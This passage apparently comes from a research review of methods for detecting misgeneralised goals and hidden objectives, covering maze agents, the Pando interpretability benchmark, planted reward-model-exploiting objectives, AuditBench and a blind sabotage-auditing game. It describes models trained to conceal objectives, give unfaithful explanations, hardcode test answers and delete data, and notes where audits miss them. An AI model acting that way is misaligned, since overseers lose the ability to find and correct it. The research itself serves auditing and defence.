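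This is weaker than it sounds. The figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed that rule, so flagging every model would have been right 67% of the time. They also imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 14 of the other 26, a false-positive rate above 50%. The AUC, measured with a slightly different label, was 0.76.

### Predicting goals from training history

Brown and Young (2026) offer a stronger baseline for reinforcement learning in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. It uses an agent's training history and none of its internals. They trained 298 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, some with one goal and others with two in succession. They recorded which object each agent reached first in 276 pairings, including colours and shapes it had never seen. The choices were fairly consistent. A single score per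 object, fitted to some of an agent's choices, predicted which object it reached first more often in about 90% of the remaining pairings.

Their model gives each feature a value, and an object's value is the sum over its features. Training on a goal adjusts the values of that goal's features until their total reaches a fixed level. Suppose this level is 2, all values start at 0 and every feature is equally easy to learn. Training on a red diamond gives "red" and "diamond" a value of 1 each. If the agent then trains on a red cross, "red" supplies 1 of the required 2, and the two features split the remaining 1 equally, so "red" rises to 1.5 and "cross" to 0.5. The red diamond now has a value of 2.5 and the red cross 2, so the model predicts that the agent will still prefer its first goal, by odds of about 1.6 to 1.

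The full model also estimates how easily agents learn each feature and how much training on one affects the others. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained on one goal, it still predicted the choices of agents trained on two. A version that ignored the order of the goals did almost as well, so the order seems to matter less than the example suggests.

Brown and Young's agents generally favoured shape over colour, but the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Which feature an agent prefers may depend on the particular objects or the network. Brown and Young used one architecture and one random seed for each training sequence, so their estimates may not hold for other agents.

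### Reading and editing goals inside agents

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one of 15 networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in corner regions of different sizes. During this network's training, the cheese could be anywhere in the five-by-five region at the top right. In new mazes, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

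Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged. Always predicting "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the paths split, was right 82.4% of the time. The network's goal therefore depended partly on the situation, and a detector that assigned it a single goal would often be wrong. But the statistical model isn't a detector in the sense needed here, because they fitted it to choices in mazes that distinguish the two goals.

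They found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network marked the position of the cheese. They replaced these channels' activations with ones from other mazes and checked whether the network's preferred move changed where the paths split. It changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a large positive value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect, so the 11 channels are probably not the whole mechanism.

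Mini and colleagues also subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Removing this difference from the network's activations made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the agent there, while subtracting it had no effect. These edits show that information about the cheese influences the agent, but not which goal it will pursue in an unedited maze, since the network contained the cheese channels even when the agent ignored the cheese.

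In CoinRun, the information may be missing altogether. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a misgeneralizing agent could ask an expert for its next move. Methods that triggered a request when the agent was uncertain about its action did so mostly at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin. A method based on unusual activations inside the agent did about as well as asking at random times.

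To see how much better a method could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies on the test levels to decide when to ask. The policy that saw the game image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The policy that saw only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, and seemed to respond to ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's features don't represent the coin. If so, a probe could rule out "get the coin" as the agent's goal. But they inferred this from the policies' behaviour, and probing the features and earlier layers directly would be a better test.

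Attribution on the same kind of agent gave less clear results. Langosco and colleagues found that the end wall in the image affected the critic's estimate at least as much as the coin did. That might have made a researcher suspicious of the wall, but it wouldn't have shown that the agent's actual tendency was to move right.

### Rivals that nobody planned

All these tests require someone to think of the rival goal first. A tester who hasn't thought of "reach the corner" has no particular reason to move the cheese, and one who hasn't thought of counting brackets has no reason to collect badly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

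Even in a tiny task, a list of rival rules can be incomplete. Li and colleagues planned for two rules, but 18 of their one-layer models followed a third on the separating strings, answering true if the first bracket was an opening one. These models agreed with the nesting rule about 55% of the time, so a 50% cutoff would have labelled them as following it. Listing every rule that fits the training data would also have missed the third rule, because it gets half of the false strings in that data wrong. The models apparently learned it early and later suppressed it only on strings like those in training.

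*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a test of intention that doesn't require knowing the agent's goal. The tester guarantees an outcome, such as getting the coin, and sees whether the agent changes its behaviour. If it doesn't, getting the coin was not its reason for acting. The test can rule out the intended goal without identifying a rival goal, but it still depends on which outcome and situation the tester chooses.

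Some methods search for the rival goal automatically. Armstrong and colleagues gave an algorithm images, but no rewards, from 50 levels where the coin had been moved. It produced two candidate reward functions that matched "get the coin" and "go right". After a person chose between two example images, further training on the selected reward raised the share of coins collected to 71.70%. The algorithm is proprietary, and it needed images from levels where the two goals already led to different behavior.

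Other methods use a partly trained model to find the examples where the two rules disagree. They assume the model has learned only the spurious feature and so gets these examples wrong. Qiu and colleagues found that this worked for their parities, where the spurious rule was much simpler. It worked poorly for functions that networks learn in stages, because the networks learned parts of both rules together. Among all the examples that either were picked by such methods or were true cases of disagreement, the share that were both stayed below one half.

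Abdel Sadek and colleagues try to prevent the problem rather than detect it. Their training favours levels with high regret, where the agent earns much less than the best possible return. If an agent ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese away from the corner have high regret, so the agent sees more of them even though nobody has identified the corner as a competing goal. The most advanced version kept agents largely on the intended goal at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%, but it calculated the best possible return exactly. When it had to estimate this return from past attempts, it did worse on the keys and chests task than standard training. The method also needs a correct reward in unusual levels. If the level generator never produces a distinguishing level, the method can help only if its edits to existing levels create one.

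For language models, the possible situations and rival goals are much harder to list. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a test in which the language model Gopher evaluated arithmetic expressions and could ask for the values of unknown variables. When an expression had no unknown variables, Gopher still asked a redundant question, apparently because it had learned to ask at least one. That rival goal is easy to recognize afterwards but harder to anticipate. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* calls detecting such failures of generalization a significant challenge for current interpretability.

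Monitoring each step a language model takes may not solve this problem either. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning, and notes that the evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics. That evidence does not show that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task, where every step may look reasonable on its own.

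## Planting decision rules in language models

Researchers can ask a language model what rule it follows, which they can't do with an agent in a maze. This can work surprisingly well for models with planted rules. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character gave five attributes random weights, which never appeared in the training data. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The answers correlated with the weights implied by the models' choices at 0.54 and 0.50. For answers given before fine-tuning, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01.

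How accurately a model reports its preferences when asked depends on its training. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) planted preferences of this kind in an open model with 32 billion parameters. Partway through training, the model's choices correlated strongly with the planted preferences (0.82), but its reports correlated only weakly with its choices (0.25). Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

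Asking models about their own behaviour works much less well when nobody planted that behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with what the models did. Showing the models the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour just as well. *The Quine Test* (2026) gave one model's description of itself to a second model. The description helped the second model make the same choices as the first if an explicit policy had installed the first model's preferences, but not if those preferences were the model's ordinary ones. Planted rules may therefore be unusually easy for a model to describe.

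Tests of white-box tools are hard to interpret when a model may reveal its decision rule if asked. Suppose a tool suggests that a model's decisions depend on a car's condition, and an auditor then gets the model to confirm it. If a plain question would have produced the same answer, the tool has added nothing. *Pando* calls this problem the elicitation confounder.

Earlier benchmarks did not control for the amount of evidence each tool had. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports that white-box tools helped an auditor discover what a model was hiding, while in *AuditBench* (2026) an investigator agent did best with black-box tools. One of the *Pando* researchers notes in a personal recap, *Pando: a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods*, that *AuditBench* gave a black-box method a large budget but took its sparse autoencoder results from a fixed set of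 50 prompts. Such a comparison can't separate the quality of a tool from the amount of evidence it had.

### From a decision tree to a fine-tuned model

In the benchmark's main scenario, a model receives a description of a car and outputs a decision on whether to buy it. Each description has ten fields. Brand, colour, drivetrain, interior and condition each have two possible values, while year, horsepower, fuel economy, seats and price are whole numbers.

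To plant a rule, the researchers choose between one and four fields at random and build a decision tree in which every path tests each chosen field once. The number of fields is the tree's depth. They split numerical fields near the middle of their range and label the ends of the paths, called leaves, "yes" or "no" at random, keeping the share of "yes" answers between 40% and 60%. One possible rule of depth 2 is:

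| Condition | Colour | Buy? |
|---|---|---|
| Used | White | Yes |
| Used | Black | No |
| New | White | No |
| New | Black | Yes |

This rule is a two-bit parity, so neither field predicts the answer on its own. Some trees of the same depth are much easier. With four leaves of equal size, two must be "yes" and two "no", which allows six arrangements. Two of these depend only on condition, two depend only on colour, and two are parities. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the car rules and found that 10 of the 20 with depth 2, and 2 of the 20 with depth 3, depended on a single field. Depth is therefore only a rough measure of difficulty. The benchmark's answer key accounts for this by counting a field as part of the rule only if changing its value alters the model's output more than 1% of the time.

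The researchers then fine-tune Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, on 100,000 examples of the rule. They word the examples in about 1,000 ways and test the model in a format it has not seen, so that it can't rely on the phrasing. They keep a model only if it follows the rule on more than 95% of 2,000 test inputs. About nine in ten models pass, and the researchers retrain the rest from a new random seed.

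Each model in the benchmark is trained in one of three ways, which controls what it says about its rule. Some models learn to add a faithful explanation, such as "yes, because condition = Used". Others learn to answer only "yes" or "no". The unfaithful models learn to give correct answers with explanations drawn from a second tree, which has the same depth but uses entirely different fields. The benchmark also includes two further scenarios, choosing a film and judging whether a request violates a policy. It has 20 models for each combination of depth, explanation and scenario, for a total of 720.

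To score a tool, the researchers give an agent ten inputs with the model's answers and the tool's output on them. GPT-5.1 writes a rule from this evidence, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 other inputs. The score is the share of the model's answers that GPT-4.1 predicts correctly. One of the tools is asking the model itself. The researchers start the model's reply with its answer and the word "because", then let it continue for ten tokens.

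### How much a tool can add

*Pando* includes a proof that limits how much any tool can help. Let D be the ten labelled examples, V any explanation from the model, X a new input, Y the model's answer to it and W the tool's output. With W, the best possible predictor does at least as well as before, and its accuracy rises by at most

√( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) ).

Here I is the conditional mutual information, the amount by which W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. Its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. If a tool supplies 0.02 nats, the limit is √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

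A tool can come very close to this limit. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely before an agent sees the tool's output, and the output then moves the probability of "yes" to either 60% or 40%, each half the time. The agent's accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, and the mutual information is 0.0201 nats. But information doesn't always improve accuracy. If the probability of "yes" starts at 80% and moves to 70% or 90%, the agent should guess "yes" either way, so its accuracy stays at 80% even though the output provides about 0.03 nats of information.

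The proof uses the same reasoning. A predictor is most accurate when it guesses the more likely answer, so W can help only by changing the probability of "yes". Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the average size of that change based on how much information W provides about the answer.

If the model's explanation contains the whole rule, V and X already determine Y. The mutual information is then zero, and no tool can improve on the best use of the explanation. So an experimenter who wants to know whether a tool extracts anything new has to test it where the explanation is missing or false.

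The limit applies to an ideal predictor, which GPT-5.1 is not. A tool's output could help GPT-5.1 make better use of the ten examples without revealing anything about the model's internals. So even if an agent with the tool outperforms one with only the examples, that does not show that the tool has read something inside the model.

### The tools and their scores

The benchmark compares several kinds of white-box tool.

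- Gradient attribution measures how sensitive the model's preference for "yes" over "no" is to each word, then adds up the results for each field.
- Relevance patching (RelP) is a variant that replaces the gradient with a more stable estimate.
- The logit lens converts the activations at each layer into words, as if that layer were the last.
- The SAE tool lists the features that most affect the answer, with automatically written descriptions.
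- Circuit tracing draws a graph of how such features influence one another and the answer.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching because gradients can be misleading in deep networks. Suppose a layer divides a positive number x by its own size. The output is always 1, so the gradient is zero and x seems to contribute nothing. RelP treats the divisor as a constant and credits x with the whole output. The paper tested fast estimates of each component's effect against the effect measured by replacing its activations, using one layer type of the language model GPT-2 Large. The correlation was 0.006 for gradient-based estimates and 0.956 for RelP.

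The table gives the average accuracy on *Pando*, in percent, over all depths and scenarios. The tree search and nearest neighbour use only the ten examples and no language model.

| Evidence added to the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
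| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None (tree search) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |
| None (nearest neighbour) | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.0 |

Asking the model for explanations did best when they were faithful, even though ten tokens are too few to fully explain the deeper rules. When the explanations were unfaithful, asking did about two points worse than using the examples alone. The loss was probably this small because the agent could check the explanation against the ten correct answers. But the rules it wrote after asking still included fields from the false explanation more often than chance, while the rules based on RelP did not.

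An auditor with an ordinary model wouldn't know whether its explanations were faithful, so Atkinson and colleagues propose a white-box test. They estimated how much each part of a fine-tuned adapter contributed to a model's choices and to its reports about those choices. The two patterns had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in models with inaccurate ones. However, they built all the accurate models on a late training checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones on an early checkpoint, so the test might be detecting another difference between the checkpoints.

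Without faithful explanations, RelP was the best tool. The logit lens and the SAE tool scored within about a point of the agent with no tool, and circuit tracing was sometimes worse. The researchers tried five versions of the SAE tool, with similar results.

RelP's advantage is smaller against the tree search, which generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that disagree with any of the ten examples and takes a majority vote of the rest. The tree search doesn't look inside the model, but it closed almost half of RelP's lead when there were no explanations and nearly all of it when the explanations were unfaithful. The comparison favours the tree search, which assumes that the rule is a decision tree, whereas GPT-5.1 has to work out the form of the rule. But it shows that an agent can gain several points just by using the examples better.

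RelP has a clearer advantage in identifying the right fields. The researchers gave each written rule an F1 score for how well its fields matched the true ones. Without explanations, RelP scored 78.4%, the tree search 68.0% and the agent with no tool 61.6%. RelP therefore seems to extract information that is hard to get from the examples alone.

### Why knowing the fields is not enough

Better knowledge of the fields did not always lead to much better predictions. At depth 4, 81% of the fields the RelP agent named were correct, and it found 46% of the true fields. The agent with no tool scored 50% and 28% on the same measures. Yet the RelP agent's prediction accuracy was only 60.8%, compared with 57.2% for the agent with no tool.

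Part of the reason is that ten examples can't cover a tree with 16 leaves. Suppose an agent knew every field and threshold but had to learn each leaf's label from the examples. If the leaves are equally large, the probability that a new input falls in a leaf with at least one example is 1 − (15/16)¹⁰, or about 48%. Otherwise the agent has to guess, so its overall accuracy would be about 74%. The same calculation gives 87% at depth 3 and 97% at depth 2. A score of 61% at depth 4 is therefore less of a failure than it looks, though a better agent could score higher.

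With only three examples, RelP led the agent with no tool by about ten points, both without explanations and with unfaithful ones. The lead narrowed as the researchers supplied more examples, but the ranking of the methods stayed much the same.

Individual scores are also noisy. Wang and colleagues ran the RelP agent five times on one model of depth 3. The agent wrote structurally different rules on most runs, none of them correct, and its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. On a model of depth 1, it found the correct rule every time. Each average in the table covers 240 models and is much steadier, with a 90% confidence interval of about plus or minus two points for the language-model agents.

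### What the tools read

To find out why most tools failed, the researchers applied them to 80 car models trained without explanations. They turned each tool's output into an importance score for every field and examined why the scores varied. A useful score should depend mainly on whether the field is in the planted rule. The table shows the share of the variance that each factor explains for the five two-valued fields. The last column gives the AUC for telling whether a field is in the rule, averaged over all ten fields.

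| Tool | Which field it is | The field's value | Whether it is in the rule | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 0.90 |
| Gradient attribution | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% | 0.85 |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% | 0.50 |
| SAE, most active features | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.51 |
| SAE, most distinctive features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.51 |
| SAE, features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.50 |

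RelP's average score for colour was 1.8 when colour was outside the rule and 10.0 when it was in the rule. By contrast, the feature descriptions from the SAE tool based on distinctive features mentioned condition an average of 110 times per input when condition was outside the rule and 123 times when it was in the rule. They never mentioned colour. An agent reading this output would learn that the model represents the car's condition, as every model in the scenario does, but almost nothing about whether this model uses condition to decide.

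Correcting for this bias wouldn't improve these tools' AUCs, which were at chance on average. The researchers calculated the AUC for each field separately, comparing colour scores only with other colour scores, so a general tendency to mention one field more than another can't affect it.

The scoring method could explain some of the failures, though. For the SAE tools, the researchers counted how often a feature's description mentioned a field. The descriptions of the gradient-ranked features, such as "code structure and related programming concepts", hardly ever mentioned cars, so this count couldn't have revealed a connection with the rule. These features might still carry information that their descriptions omit. But the agents had to rely on the same descriptions, so the result does apply to the tool as an auditor would use it.

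### An automated search for something better

The researchers also had Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, try to improve the interpretability agent. It started with a combination of asking and gradient attribution, and tested 78 versions in about 25 hours for roughly $600. The same code scored 83.5% in one run on four models and 77.3% in the next, so Claude Code soon switched to testing on 40 models.

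| Models | RelP | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| Car purchase, no explanation | 80.7% | 82.7% |
| Other scenarios, no explanation | 79.2% | 80.6% |
| All scenarios, unfaithful explanations | 78.7% | 79.5% |

These gains are within the margin of error, although the agent improved more clearly at identifying fields. It added RelP early, and its later changes mostly helped GPT-5.1 use the evidence it already had. For example, it searched for single-field rules that fitted the examples, much as the tree search does, and told GPT-5.1 to check its rule against all ten examples. Attempts to use SAE features, attention weights and hidden states did not help. These results fit *Pando*'s conclusion that larger gains may require substantially new methods, but one search with a fixed set of inputs can't rule out better uses of the existing tools.

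### How far the results reach

The researchers acknowledge that their rules are simpler than most behaviour an auditor would care about. Every relevant field appears in the prompt under its own name, which makes the rules easier to find with a method that scores words. A hidden goal might depend on something no single word expresses, such as whether the user seems likely to check the answer. The recap's author therefore trusts the benchmark's negative results more than its positive ones.

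The negative results also have limits, because the researchers used SAEs trained on the original Gemma model rather than retraining them on the fine-tuned ones. They chose this mainly because of the cost, but also worried that training on relevant data would in effect give the tools more than ten examples. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning, which might have kept the models closer to the original, did not help the tools. However, when Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models by another method, the change in the logit lens's success correlated with how well the models kept their general abilities. The failures are therefore evidence against these tools as applied to these models, and a tool fitted to the fine-tuned model might do better.

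The benchmark also restricts black-box methods more than a real audit would. Its agents see ten random inputs and can't choose their own. Claude Code proposed changing field values to see how the model responded, but the researchers ruled this out. An auditor without this restriction could take one car and change each field in turn, moving each numeric field to the opposite end of its range. Ten such changes would reveal the field behind any rule of depth 1. They would also reveal both fields of a parity, since changing either one reverses the answer, whereas a parity is hard to spot in random examples. Deeper rules would take more queries, since some fields matter only when others have particular values. Investigator agents can use this strategy because they plan their own questions.

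## Planting hidden objectives and auditing for them

Anyone looking for one of *Pando*'s rules knows that it involves some of ten named fields. A hidden objective is harder to look for because it can affect a model's answers on any subject. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues planted such an objective in a language model and had four teams of researchers search for it without telling them what it was.

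The objective was to earn high scores from reward models, even where those scores are wrong. Marks and colleagues made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. For example, they give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, and lower scores to JavaScript code that contains semicolons. The researchers trained the model on invented documents describing the errors, then trained it to exploit most of them and to conceal that it was doing so.

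### An objective or a list of habits

A model that puts chocolate in recipes and leaves semicolons out of JavaScript may have learned only those two habits. Marks and colleagues therefore never rewarded the model for exploiting five of the errors, although the documents described them. The model exploited these errors too, which is the main evidence that it had learned a general objective.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. After training it on the documents, they sampled several answers to each of many prompts and counted how many of the relevant errors each answer exploited. They then trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest, leaving out every example to which any of the five held-out errors was relevant. This training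 made the model exploit both the rewarded errors and the held-out ones more often.

The increase is more informative than the final rate, because reading the documents alone might have made the model copy some of the errors. The increase came from training on other errors, so the model had apparently connected those with the held-out ones. When Sheshadri and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate high-scoring answers, it generalized poorly to the held-out errors. Training on much the same behaviour can therefore plant either an objective or a set of habits, and the experimenter has to check which one it planted.

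A model could pass this test without trying to please reward models. The documents also described AI systems that exploit the errors, so the model might have learned to act like those systems. The two goals would lead to different behaviour if, for example, someone told the model that its own reward model had none of these errors.

Sheshadri and colleagues also looked for a shared mechanism inside the model, using an SAE trained on the original Llama. Among the 20 most active features, one responded when the model quoted a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote. The same feature responded to the documents about reward models, which supports the idea that the model had linked the errors. But in the original Llama, the feature responds mostly to chemistry and technology, so an auditor who read its usual description might have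 ignored it.

### Four teams and one objective

Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read the responses. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, unusual forms of prompting and searches of the training data. The data included the documents about the errors, so a team that searched for the right thing could find text that nearly gave the answer. A developer looking for an objective that arose by accident might find no such documents. One team's failure is also weak evidence that prompting alone is insufficient, since the teams may have differed in skill.

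Two of the prompting methods had the model write something other than an assistant's reply, such as the user's next message. Marks and colleagues found that these methods revealed information about the errors in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their own copy on the same documents but used a different method for the later training, and they found that the prompting methods almost never worked on it. A tool that works on one model can therefore fail on another, even when both have the same planted objective.

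### Replacing the teams with agents

People can't play the game again once they know the answer, and few researchers have the skills to play it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the teams with language-model agents, which can start each attempt with no memory of earlier ones. The investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it had settled on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

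At least one of four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would succeed 43% of the time. Combining many attempts therefore helped less than it could have. The agents may have shared mistaken hypotheses, or the combining step may have overlooked correct ones.

Repeated attempts also let researchers measure how much each tool helps. Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to the agent's success. But they developed the agent on the same game they used to test it, so its success rate may be too high.

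They built two other agents. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other looks for concerning behaviour without being told what to expect. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person then had to review the many conversations it had marked as suspicious.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* extends this approach to 14 behaviours, planted in Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others are rarer; one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

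The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents about a fictional model with that behaviour. They then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. The first uses only example answers that reveal nothing, while the second, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), also penalizes answers that confess. With fourteen behaviours, two planting methods and two methods of discouraging confession, this produced 56 models.

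To check that the planting had worked, the researchers tested each model on 50 scenarios designed to bring out its planted behaviour. Every model showed the behaviour more than the original Llama did. The planting method also affected how often the models confessed. Before the training against confession, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%, according to *AuditBench*'s announcement.

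The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It writes up to 25,000 tokens while investigating and then submits up to ten guesses. Another language model compares the guesses with the true behaviour, and the run succeeds if any guess matches. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

The agent can always chat with the model. One additional tool has the model continue raw text, another has it write the user's messages, and a third has it continue a reply whose first words the agent has chosen. In the "scaffolded" versions, a second language model writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time, so the agent doesn't have to think of them.

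| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded reply openings | 51.6% |
| One of these three without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Honesty steering adds a direction to the model's activations that is meant to make it more honest. The differences at the two ends of the table are large. Smaller differences may not hold for other behaviours, since the 896 runs behind each figure cover only 14 behaviours.

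The training method affected the results as much as the tools did. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, the document-trained models without KTO, and in 22.2% on the hardest group, the conversation-trained models with KTO. In the hardest group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 did worse.

Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models without KTO and 82.6% on those with it. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on the conversation-trained models. The tool has a model continue a text, and the document-trained models had learned to continue documents that describe the planted behaviour, so much of its success may come from how the researchers planted the behaviours. The effect of white-box tools also depended on the training. They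 raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group, made little difference on the conversation-trained models without KTO, and lowered the rate by almost four points on those with KTO.

### When evidence doesn't lead to an answer

*AuditBench* also tested each tool without the agent. A language model that knew the planted behaviour was given the tool's output and asked whether it would help an auditor who did not know it. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the agent. The paper calls this the tool-to-agent gap.

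The SAE tool succeeded in some cases and failed in others. One model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when someone discusses specific legislation. In the document-trained version without KTO, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. The tool listed features related to AI governance and regulation, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared. The agent did even better with other tools, succeeding in 14 runs with activation oracles (language models trained to describe activations in words) and in 15 with each of two of the scaffolded tools.

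Another model writes code that passes tests by hardcoding the expected answers when it can't solve the problem. The SAE tool listed a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of programming competitions. But the agent only asked general questions about puzzles and code and never gave the model an impossible problem, so it missed the behaviour.

Hindsight explains part of the gap. The programming feature is an obvious clue to someone who knows about the hardcoding, but an auditor sees it among many other features and has to think of hardcoding without help. The same thing happened with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries of one model described it becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but agents took this for flattery.

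Agents also made poor use of good tools. Those given text completion without scaffolding did not use it at all in two thirds of runs. They succeeded in only about 15% of runs even on document-trained models whose behaviours the scaffolded version reliably revealed.

Other tools distracted the agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. This helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. Deference to mistaken users came up in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 without, while concern for animal welfare came up in 37 with Petri and 60 without. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the agents then investigated.

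The gap affects how to interpret a tool's benchmark score. When an agent fails with a tool, a better agent might succeed with the same output. A tool that passes only the test in which the judge knows the answer may not help an auditor, who doesn't know it.

### What counts as a success

Allowing ten guesses makes success easier. If each guess independently had a 5% chance of matching the planted behaviour by luck, at least one of the ten would match about 40% of the time. The actual chance is unknown, but it should be low for a behaviour as specific as praising only Anthropic researchers, and higher for flattery, which an auditor might suspect in any chatbot. The judge is told to reject vague guesses, which reduces the problem. A direct check would be to count how often the guesses made about one model match the behaviours planted in the others.

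The scoring can also count correct findings as failures. The researchers did not remove Llama's existing faults, so an agent might find a real problem that nobody planted and get no credit for it. In an actual audit, that finding could be as valuable as the planted one.

Training can also add faults. The researchers searched 11,060 of the agents' transcripts for unintended behaviours and found that some models continued past the end of their own answer and invented a reply from the user. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts, almost all of them from KTO models. The cause was an error in the training data, where on average 11.2% of examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the rate of invented replies on a set of test prompts fell from 66.3%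 to 0.6%.

Some planted behaviours may also be too weak to find. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened 13 models from a second version of the benchmark, based on the smaller model Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their planted behaviour clearly enough, compared with the original Qwen, to meet a standard the researchers had set in advance. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, the reason may be a weak behaviour rather than a flaw in the auditing tool.

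### Models with nothing planted

All 56 target models in *AuditBench* have a planted behaviour, and the agent's instructions state that there is one to find. The success rates therefore don't show what the agent would report about a model with nothing planted. Since the instructions encourage it to submit nearly ten guesses if it can support them, it might well falsely report several planted behaviours in such a model.

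Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included benign models in a blind auditing game at Anthropic, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to study the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

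Labelling the five models by coin toss would get all five right one time in 32, so this result is unlikely to be luck. It is weaker evidence about false alarms, because the game included only two benign models. The auditor also had some suspicions about the benign models, one of which had given a false report while acting as a monitor.

The automated agent's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent nearly always noted the sabotage when it summarized single conversations, but this evidence was lost in the averages because all five models, including the two benign ones, often behaved badly in minor ways. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. All five models scored higher than the version of Claude that Anthropic had released, which behaved better. Compared with that version, the three saboteurs would have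 stood out from their scores alone, but so would the two benign models. Whether a method appears to work can therefore depend on which clean models are used for comparison.

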